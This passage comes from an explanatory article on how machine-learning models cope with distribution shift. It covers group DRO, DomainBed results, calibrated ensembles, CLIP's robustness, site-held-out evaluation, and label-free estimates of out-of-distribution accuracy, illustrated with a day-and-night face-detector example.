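| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. This is a very favorable trade-off, but ERM stays on the frontier for all three datasets because it has the highest average accuracy. Upweighting drops off the frontier on MultiNLI, where ERM beats it on both measures.

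Some comparisons in the same paper make group DRO look better than it does when each method is tuned separately. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 28 points higher than ERM's with separate tuning. The gap was 63 points with strong weight decay (84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM), but that setting made ERM much worse than usual.

A further adjustment accounts for group size. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures show a waterbird on land, and accuracy on that group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a number the developer chooses. With C = 2, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 5,600 only 0.03. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to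 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1.

### When a group has only eight training pictures

Even the smallest group in those experiments had dozens of training examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO with four other correction methods under much harsher conditions. On four of their five datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images, and a minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was too small to rearrange this way, so they kept its natural imbalance. Delzer and Bender first trained a network by ERM, and all the methods started from that network.

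Three of the methods use tools for explaining a model's decisions, and these generally did better than the two conventional methods, group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a set with the same number of examples from every group. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight pictures, that set has 32 pictures.

The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). An image generator changes each training picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has changed too. If a smiling face is still smiling and only a watermark has become fainter, the model was relying on the watermark. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This makes CFKD both a training method and a way to broaden the data, because it supplies the minority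 examples that the developer lacked.

The comparison isn't quite even. CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs the teacher. An unbiased model can be the teacher in experiments, but in practice a human expert would have to do it. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. Delzer and Bender used group DRO to repair a network that was already biased, whereas developers typically use it from the start of training. Their main measure is the average of the four groups' accuracies, which doesn't show how much each correction reduced ID accuracy.

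Their most useful finding may be about choosing settings such as penalty strength or training length. If a group has only two validation pictures, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 60% of such pictures will get both right 36% of the time, so about seven of 20 such models would score 100%. A model that is right on 90% would tie with or lose to a 60% model in about 45% of comparisons, if their errors are independent.

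Averaging accuracy over groups doesn't help when some groups are very small. In a validation set with groups of 98, 2, 2 and 98 pictures, one minority picture moves the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, while one majority picture moves it by about a quarter of a point. Delzer and Bender conclude that so few minority examples make the choice of settings unreliable. They also tried labeling groups automatically with a tool that sorts pictures by the regions that influenced the model, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

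### How much change to guard against

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) protects only against new mixtures of the groups the developer listed. Other forms of DRO protect against a range of possible distributions, and the size of that range determines how conservative the model is.

The earlier regression shows this. Its spurious feature has strength a, which is 1 in training. Suppose the developer picks the weights that give the lowest error in the worst case over some range of a:

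| Range guarded against | Weights (core, spurious) | Error at a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 only | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.44, 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Guarding against a mild weakening of the cue raises the error in the training setting by only 0.03, while guarding against its complete loss raises it by 0.17 and makes the model ignore the cue entirely. Extending the range to −1 has no further effect. If a never falls below 0.5, a developer who guards against a = 0 gets a higher error in every setting that occurs.

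Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a general version. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far one would have to move the examples, on average, to turn one into the other. The model guards against every distribution within a radius r of the training data, and its error in the new setting, compared with the best possible model there, satisfies

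error ≤ L · (distance from the new setting to the nearest guarded-against distribution) + penalty(r) + a remainder that doesn't depend on r

Here L limits how quickly the loss can change as an example changes. A larger r shrinks the first term, because the protected range comes closer to the new setting, but it also raises the penalty. With L = 1, a new setting at distance 3 and an illustrative penalty of r/2, the bound without the remainder is 3 with no protection and 1.5 with r = 3. It returns to 3 with r = 6, so by this measure guarding against a shift twice as large as the real one is no better than having no protection.

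These are upper limits, so a lower one means a better guarantee but not necessarily a lower error. A developer also can't use them to choose r without some idea of the coming shift. Li and colleagues therefore compare this approach with robust satisficing, in which the developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. Training then limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as conditions move away from the training data. Their theory favours the radius when the developer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction. If the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can give the better guarantee.

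Their main application is stock planning. When demand may rise, a company following the robust plans orders more stock in advance and relies less on emergency orders and transfers between sites. It pays for the extra stock even if demand stays the same.

### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Domain generalisation aims to guard against unknown settings. A model trains on several settings and is then tested on a new one. DomainBed, the benchmark on which ordinary training matched the specialised methods, covers seven datasets. Two contain coloured or rotated handwritten digits. The other five contain pictures that vary by style, collection or camera trap.

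Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each setting in turn, tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for every method, and repeated everything three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. They also compared picking the best of the 20 by accuracy on new examples from the training settings, on a training setting held out for this purpose, and on the test setting itself. Developers can use the first two, but the third is possible only in an experiment. The table shows average OOD accuracy for five of the nine methods.

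| Method | Picked on the training settings | Picked on a held-out training setting | Picked on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features that share the same best last layer in every training setting. MMD, like CORAL, is designed to make the features statistically similar across settings. None of the nine methods beat ERM by more than one point on average, however the researchers selected the trained models.

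Group DRO did slightly worse than ERM on DomainBed, despite doing well on Waterbirds. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, every group in the test had also appeared in training, and the groups marked the exact cue that would fail. In DomainBed, the groups are whole training settings and the test setting is new, so it lies outside the mixtures of training groups that group DRO guards against. Most of group DRO's deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Without DomainNet, group DRO averages 70.9% and ERM 71.3%.

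On the coloured digits, the scores depended heavily on how the researchers chose the model. When they used data from the training settings to choose, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used data from the test setting, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could produce a considerably better model, but nothing in the training settings showed which version it was.

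ERM itself had improved, and it beat the best published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it scored 67.5% against the previous best of 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the improvement to a larger network, randomly altered training pictures and careful tuning, all standard ways to raise ID accuracy. This looks more like an outward shift in the trade-off than anything the specialised methods added.

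### What later work changed

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mainly criticizes DomainBed for using networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Some of the supposedly new test settings consist of similar photographs, so a high score there may come from pretraining rather than from anything learned across the training settings.

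One experiment compared training only the last layer with training the whole network. On Office-Home, last-layer training scored 67.9% and full training 65.5%, even though last-layer training makes much less use of the task's own data. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, last-layer training did as well as full training only when the test pictures were photographs (97.7% against 97.4%). On sketches, it scored 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for full training.

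When the researchers switched to a network pretrained without labels, the advantage on Office-Home reversed, with 43.4% for training only the last layer and 57.3% for training the whole network. This supports their explanation, but last-layer training can also do better because full training distorts good features, as in the LP-FT experiments. In one of those, last-layer training did better on pictures of new kinds of animal even though the network had been pretrained without labels.

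Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining models without labels, or not pretraining them at all, and testing each trained model in several new settings so that nobody can tune it to just one. When they reran ten methods under these rules, the ranking changed. The old ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method learns most from varied training data. This problem matters less to a developer who will use a pretrained network anyway and only wants the most accurate result.

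Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism that spurious features aren't harmful in most of these datasets also limits what we can conclude from a tie with ERM on DomainBed. But Delzer and Bender cite several later benchmarks with mixed results, and in some of them ERM again did as well as the methods meant to improve on it.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

A developer can train two models instead of one and combine their answers. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) pair a standard model, which is usually better on in-distribution data, with a robust model, which is usually better on out-of-distribution data. They correct each model's probabilities, a step called calibration, and then average the two models' probabilities for each answer.

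Calibration matters when averaging models' probabilities because networks are often overconfident, and to different degrees. Suppose the standard model gives a 99% probability of "no face" and the robust model gives 90% for "face". The average probability of a face is (1% + 90%) / 2 = 45.5%, so the answer is "no face". But suppose the standard model is usually 99% confident and right only 80% of the time. Dividing its scores by about 3.3 before turning them into probabilities lowers the 99% to 80%. The average for "face" is then (20% + 90%) / 2 = 55%, so the answer changes to "face". The developer picks each model's divisor so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on ID validation data. This requires no OOD examples.

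Each cell below gives ID accuracy and then OOD accuracy:

| Change | Standard model | Robust model | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite data on land cover, other continents → Africa | 76.9% / 55.7% | 72.7% / 60.4% | 77.2% / 60.8% |
| Satellite pictures of cropland, three US states → two others | 95.3% / 85.6% | 95.1% / 89.8% | 95.6% / 91.3% |
| Kinds of object → new subtypes (Entity-30) | 93.6% / 60.7% | 90.7% / 63.2% | 93.7% / 64.7% |
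| Faces without hats → faces with hats | 90.4% / 74.5% | 94.5% / 76.3% | 94.5% / 77.6% |
| Average over eleven natural changes | 88.7% / 65.2% | 86.8% / 72.3% | 90.3% / 74.5% |

On average, the ensemble beats both models on both measures, so it shifts the frontier outward. Some individual margins, such as the 0.4 points on African land cover, are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The face data also had no trade-off to remove, because the robust model was already better both with and without hats.

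An ensemble of two models takes twice the computation of one, and two models of any kind usually beat one. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared mixed pairs, with one standard and one robust model, to pairs of the same kind on six datasets. Pairs of standard models averaged 90.7% accuracy in-distribution (ID) and 68.8% out-of-distribution (OOD), pairs of robust models averaged 89.7% and 76.2%, and mixed pairs averaged 91.8% and 76.5%. Mixed pairs were about two points more accurate ID than pairs of robust models, but only 0.3 points more accurate OOD.

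They also tried tuning the models' weights for ID validation accuracy. Over fourteen datasets, this gave an OOD accuracy of 72.1%, against 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble, with about the same ID accuracy. Tuning for ID accuracy tends to favour the standard model, and ID validation data doesn't measure the resulting loss in OOD accuracy.

The method works less well when a spurious feature's correlation with the correct answer reverses. If the feature disappears, the standard model's output has low confidence, so the robust model determines the ensemble's prediction. If the correlation only weakens, the feature still favors the correct answer. But a reversed correlation pushes the standard model toward the wrong answer, sometimes strongly enough to outweigh the robust model. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble's error then lies between those of the two models, assuming that the models'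 outputs are independent given the correct answer.

This happened on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy averaged 61% for the standard models and 83% for the robust ones, which were trained with group DRO. The ensemble's overall averages imply that its worst-group accuracy on these datasets was about 75%, so combining the models lowered it by roughly eight points compared with using the robust model alone. The guarantee for weakened and missing features can also fail if some answers become more or less common in the new setting.

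### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12. CLIP differed from those models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its smaller drop: the number of training pictures, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the training loss that matches pictures with captions.

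Two earlier studies, by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, had ruled out the number of training images as the source of effective robustness, since training on random subsets of a dataset left effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained CLIP models on the pictures with these captions and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. The CLIP models fell roughly on the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions had not made them more robust than their ID accuracy predicted. These models reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison only covers a range well below the original CLIP's 76.6%.

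They also ran the reverse experiment, training without a language model on YFCC-15M, a varied collection of captioned pictures. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it using ImageNet labels derived from the captions by simple text matching. The resulting network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP on the same collection.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training pictures. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied web pictures without having people label each one consistently. The experiments are strong evidence that the source of the pictures matters more than the captions or the loss. They are weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because web pictures differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, including subject, style and quality.

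### More data or more varied data

Adding pictures of the same kind usually raises ID and OOD accuracy together. In a side experiment by Fang and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on 197,000 pictures with their titles scored 15.7% on ImageNet and 12.2% on ImageNet-V2. Training on 459,000 pictures, including some with titles in other languages, raised the scores to 26.2% and 20.7%. Improving both scores shifts the frontier outward, even though effective robustness hardly changes. More varied data can raise effective robustness as well.

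Variety can also lower accuracy in one of the original settings. In the regression, mixing in examples where the spurious feature is only noise raised the error where the feature works. How much depends on the mixture:

| Share of training examples with a = 0 | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.335 | 0.627 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 0.537 |

Taking the first tenth of the training examples from the new setting worsens performance in the old setting by 0.002 and improves it in the new one by 0.039, about twenty times as much. Going from a tenth to a half brings a gain only about two and a half times as large as the loss. A small number of examples from a new setting may therefore protect a model there with little loss in the old setting, at least when the model has enough data to estimate its weights well.

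Real cases of such a loss are less clear. The pneumonia network trained on two hospitals did slightly worse at one of them than the network trained only there, but the difference was within the margins of error. The robot policy OpenVLA-OFT lost 4.6 points when trained on all four groups of tasks at once, but those groups are different jobs rather than the same job under different conditions, so the loss may come from having more to learn. Adding a setting can also create a new shortcut, as it did when Zech and colleagues pooled hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

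## How should one choose and test a model when conditions will change?

The choice between detectors A and B from the first section depends mostly on how often the detector will work in the dark. A is right on 98% of daytime photographs and 60% of night ones, and B on 93% and 88%. If q is the share of night photographs, their average accuracies in percent are

A: 98 − 38q

B: 93 − 5q

The two averages are equal when 33q = 5, so B has the higher average once more than about 15% of the photographs are taken at night. If 30% are taken at night, A averages 86.6% and B averages 91.5%.

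### When mistakes differ in cost, or the share is unknown

Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a missed face at night does as much harm as five other mistakes, and half the photographs contain a face. At night, A misses 70% of faces and B misses 14%, and both raise a false alarm on 10% of empty frames. These rates match their night accuracies of 60% and 88%. If every other mistake counts as 1, the average harm per night photograph is 1.80 with A and 0.40 with B, and the average per daytime photograph is 0.02 with A and 0.07 with B. B now does less harm overall if night photographs make up more than about 3.4% of the total.

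The same accuracies could also favour A. If A found every face at night but raised false alarms on 80% of empty frames, its night cost would be 0.40, the same as B's. A would then have the lower cost for any mixture that included some daytime photographs. A buyer therefore needs separate rates for missed faces and false alarms.

A buyer who doesn't know the share of night photographs may be able to estimate it from the camera's time stamps, without labelling any photographs. Otherwise, the buyer can compare how much accuracy each choice could lose. B is at most 5 points less accurate than A, when every photograph is taken by day, while A can be 28 points less accurate than B. That favours B for a buyer who knows nothing about the site. But a buyer who is sure that the share will stay between 5% and 10% should choose A, which is more accurate throughout that range, even though its accuracy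 in its worst setting is much lower than B's.

### Switching between specialised models

A system with a clock or a light sensor can run A by day and B at night. If 30% of photographs were taken at night, the system would be right on 95.0% of all photographs, more than either detector alone. Replacing B with a detector specialized for night photographs that is right on 90% of them would raise the overall accuracy to 95.6%.

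Switching between models requires the developer to know the settings in advance and have a good model for each. The device needs room for both models, and some signal has to identify the setting before the system answers. That signal will sometimes be wrong. If the system picks the wrong detector for 10% of photographs in each setting, its average falls to 93.8%. B alone does better only if the system picks wrongly more than about 29% of the time. This calculation assumes that the photographs given to the wrong detector are no harder than the others, which is optimistic, since many would be taken at dusk. Wrong picks also lower the average more when the second model is a night specialist that does badly in daylight.

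Unforeseen conditions are a bigger problem. In thick fog at noon, a light sensor indicates day and the system runs A, although neither detector was trained on fog. Testing on more day and night photographs would not reveal this. The developer can add a third outcome, "unfamiliar", that passes the photograph to the more general detector or to a person, but then the system needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar photographs. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) list several attempts to handle unfamiliar scenes in self-driving research, including estimating a model's uncertainty and comparing several models. They point out that researchers usually test each method only on the kind of change they have chosen themselves. A developer should therefore test the whole system, including the switch, on conditions that played no part in building it.

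### What to measure

Accuracy in each setting is the most useful result to ask for, because a buyer can use it to calculate the average for any mix of settings. The lowest of these accuracies shows the worst case. Part of the drop from day to night may come from harder photographs, so comparing each detector's night accuracy with that of a detector trained for the night is more useful than looking at the drop alone. If the night-trained detector reaches 90%, training on night photographs could raise A's accuracy by up to 30 points but B's by only 2.

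Ideally, this comparison would use two models trained on equal amounts of data, one on data from the old setting and the other on data from the new one. This requires as many labelled examples from the new setting as from the old, which Koh and colleagues did not have for any of their ten datasets. Where possible, they instead trained a model on a mix of data from both settings, as with the wheat fields, and kept the total amount about the same. For satellite pictures, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with the mixed data and 32.3% without it. This method can understate the loss in accuracy, because the mixed model has to work in both settings.

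The test should also use the labels that the buyer needs. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, fine-tuned DeepFaune, a French-led model that identifies animals in camera-trap pictures, on 28 British classes. On pictures from a British volunteer project, his version was right 88.8% of the time, while a newer DeepFaune and another general model both scored below 60%. Much of that gap came from the labels. DeepFaune labels every squirrel "squirrel", but British conservationists need to tell protected red squirrels from invasive grey ones. When Fergus scored both models on DeepFaune's coarser labels, the newer DeepFaune got 91.4% and his version still got 88.8%, so his version was better only for users who need the British labels.

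### Quality and stability

ControlledShifts is a test for models that predict where road users will move next. Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 driving scenes and made three tests, each holding out an unusual kind of scene instead of splitting the scenes at random. The first test used the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, with those road users removed. The second used the scenes that mattered most for safety, and the third used scenes with road layouts unlike the rest.

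They give each model two scores. Quality compares it with a simple reference model that sees only the vehicle's own past movement:

quality = reference model's error / model's error

Stability compares the model with a copy of itself trained and tested on a random split:

stability = error with the random split / error with the unusual scenes held out

Both scores combine five measures of error across familiar and held-out scenes, and higher is better. The first two columns in the table below give the published scores, averaged over the three tests. The last two columns cover the held-out safety scenes and show how far the best of six predictions was from the road user's true final position, and how often a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

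| Model | Quality | Stability | Final position error | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.4 m | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.3 m | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.5 m | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 4.1 m | 7.8% |
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.03 | 11.3 m | 5.3% |

The reference model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. Like the broken detector C, it had little accuracy to lose. Its position error was only 3% larger on the held-out safety scenes than on familiar ones, compared with 11% for Wayformer, but it missed by 11.3 metres.

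The quality score can also be misleading. Wayformer has the highest quality, but it predicted more collisions than the reference model did. AutoBot predicted the fewest collisions, though it doesn't rank first on either score.

A stability above 1 doesn't mean that a model improved under the shift. The reference model's high average comes from the road-layout test, where its position errors were smaller than with the random split even on familiar scenes, probably because those scenes were easier for it. The researchers also trained each model only once per test, so small differences such as 0.97 versus 0.99 may be due to chance.

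### Hold out whole cameras

A fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times, so if a developer splits its pictures at random between training and test sets, a model can do well on the test by recognising the background. Fergus cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which the best animal classifier scored 95.6% at the locations it was trained on and 68.7% at new ones. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) reports that the yearly iWildCam contests from 2018 to 2021 kept every test camera out of the training data for the same reason.

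*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows how to measure accuracy at both familiar and new locations. The researchers set aside nine of 20 camera locations for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, they kept the pictures from odd-numbered days to test accuracy at familiar locations. They alternated days because splitting at a single date would have added seasonal changes in plants and animals.

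A random split can also change which option looks best. Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, compared colour and near-infrared cameras for finding drivable ground on Korean farms. The dataset's own split keeps each recording whole but puts recordings of the same fields in both training and test data. With that split, near-infrared beat colour at finding the edges of rice paddies by an average of 0.127 in intersection over union. When Kang kept the training and test sites separate, near-infrared trailed by 0.013, and neither camera found the edges well.

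Holding out a single site isn't enough either. On tilled paddies, using both cameras beat colour alone by 0.032 at one held-out site and 0.010 at another, but lost by 0.075 at the third. A developer with only a few sites should hold out each in turn and report every result.

The margin of error should also reflect the number of sites. Ten thousand pictures from ten cameras provide much less evidence about how a model will perform on a new camera than ten thousand pictures each from a different camera would. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) therefore calculates the margin for its camera-trap models by repeatedly drawing whole camera sites at random instead of single pictures. The newer DeepFaune led Fergus's version by 2.6 points on 20,212 pictures, which would be ample if the pictures were independent. But when Fergus drew whole contributors instead, the lead was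 no longer statistically significant.

Developers also need held-out data for choosing between versions of a model. Koh and colleagues used separate cameras for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. A developer with 30 cameras might use 20 for training and five for each of the other two steps. Choosing on new pictures from the training cameras is riskier, since Teney and colleagues found that the version with the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy was often not the best one elsewhere. The validation set also needs enough examples from each important group, because two pictures of a rare group are too few to tell good versions from bad ones.

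### When there are no labels from the new setting

A few labels may be enough to choose between two detectors. If A's true accuracy at night is 60% and B's is 88%, 100 labelled night photographs will almost always show which is better. Telling 88% from 90% takes roughly 2,000, or somewhat fewer if both detectors classify the same photographs. In either case, the photographs should come from many cameras.

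A developer who can't label anything from the new setting can imitate the change with existing data. For example, they can hold out the darkest 15% of the daytime photographs to stand in for night, though dim daylight is only a rough substitute. ControlledShifts uses a similar method.

Another option is to estimate out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy from agreement, the share of photographs on which two models give the same answer. Measuring agreement takes no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when neural networks form a linear trend in accuracy, pairs of them also form one in agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

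1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on ID photographs and on unlabelled OOD photographs.
2. Fit a line through these points on the probit scale.
3. Put a model's ID accuracy into the equation of that line to get its predicted OOD accuracy.

For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line is

probit(OOD agreement) = 0.972 · probit(ID agreement) − 0.274

A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.842. The line maps this to 0.544, which corresponds to 70.7% accuracy. The true accuracy line gives 68.7%, so the prediction is two points too high.

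A refined version of the method was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average on the eight datasets with a strong linear trend. The error was about 5 points on the tissue slides and the camera traps, where the trend was weak. The developer gets some warning of the larger error, because the agreement points don't form a clear line there either. The method needs at least three models, but these can be saved copies from a single training run.

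Agreement between models is misleading when they make the same mistakes. If two face detectors both rely on a glass door as a cue, they will agree that an empty doorway contains a face. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that the method would systematically overestimate OOD accuracy when the data contain a spurious correlation. This limitation is serious because spurious features are a main reason accuracy falls in new settings.

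*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting out-of-distribution (OOD) performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was above 0.7. The table also shows thresholded confidence. This method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of in-distribution examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. It then predicts OOD accuracy as the share of new examples above the threshold.

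| OOD data | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digital damage | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
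| Chest radiographs of ill women | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. But no method was effective on either camera-trap dataset, and these are the closest to the case of a face detector used on a new camera. On the tissue slides, agreement tended to rank the better models lower, so a hospital that relied on it would probably have chosen a poor one.

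More recent work has improved the estimates only slightly. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP as a second model, so that the estimate doesn't depend only on the model under test. Its estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. An error of that size could easily hide A's 5-point lead by day, though perhaps not its 28-point deficit at night. These methods are more useful for deciding which photographs to label first than for replacing the labels.

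### Testing in the place of use

Public guidance has recommended testing models where they will be used, especially for facial recognition, which identifies whose face is in a picture. In *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology*, a Stanford University policy brief, Ho, Black and colleagues (2020) note that vendors may develop a system with clear, well-lit pictures, and police may then use it on body-camera footage. They want governments and businesses to buy a system only if it gives accurate results on the buyer's own kind of pictures. They also want vendors to give buyers enough access to label their own test data, keep some of it back, and set the scores that a system must reach before use.

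The brief also recommends regular retesting. With each new version, the vendor should publish what has changed and how accuracy varies with image quality and between demographic groups. A large enough change could trigger a new test. Ho and colleagues supported a moratorium on police and government use until a better testing framework existed.

The brief adds that testing the model alone is not enough, because people use the same output differently. One police department may require a higher confidence score than another before acting on a match, and officers may trust the system too much or ignore it. The brief therefore recommends experiments that compare decisions made with and without the system.

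The European Union's AI Act sets no thresholds for robustness, so a buyer has to set them. For the face detector, a contract could require at least 85% accuracy on night photographs from five of the buyer's cameras that the vendor has not used for training or tuning. It could set a separate limit on missed faces and require a new test whenever the buyer replaces the cameras or the vendor updates the model.
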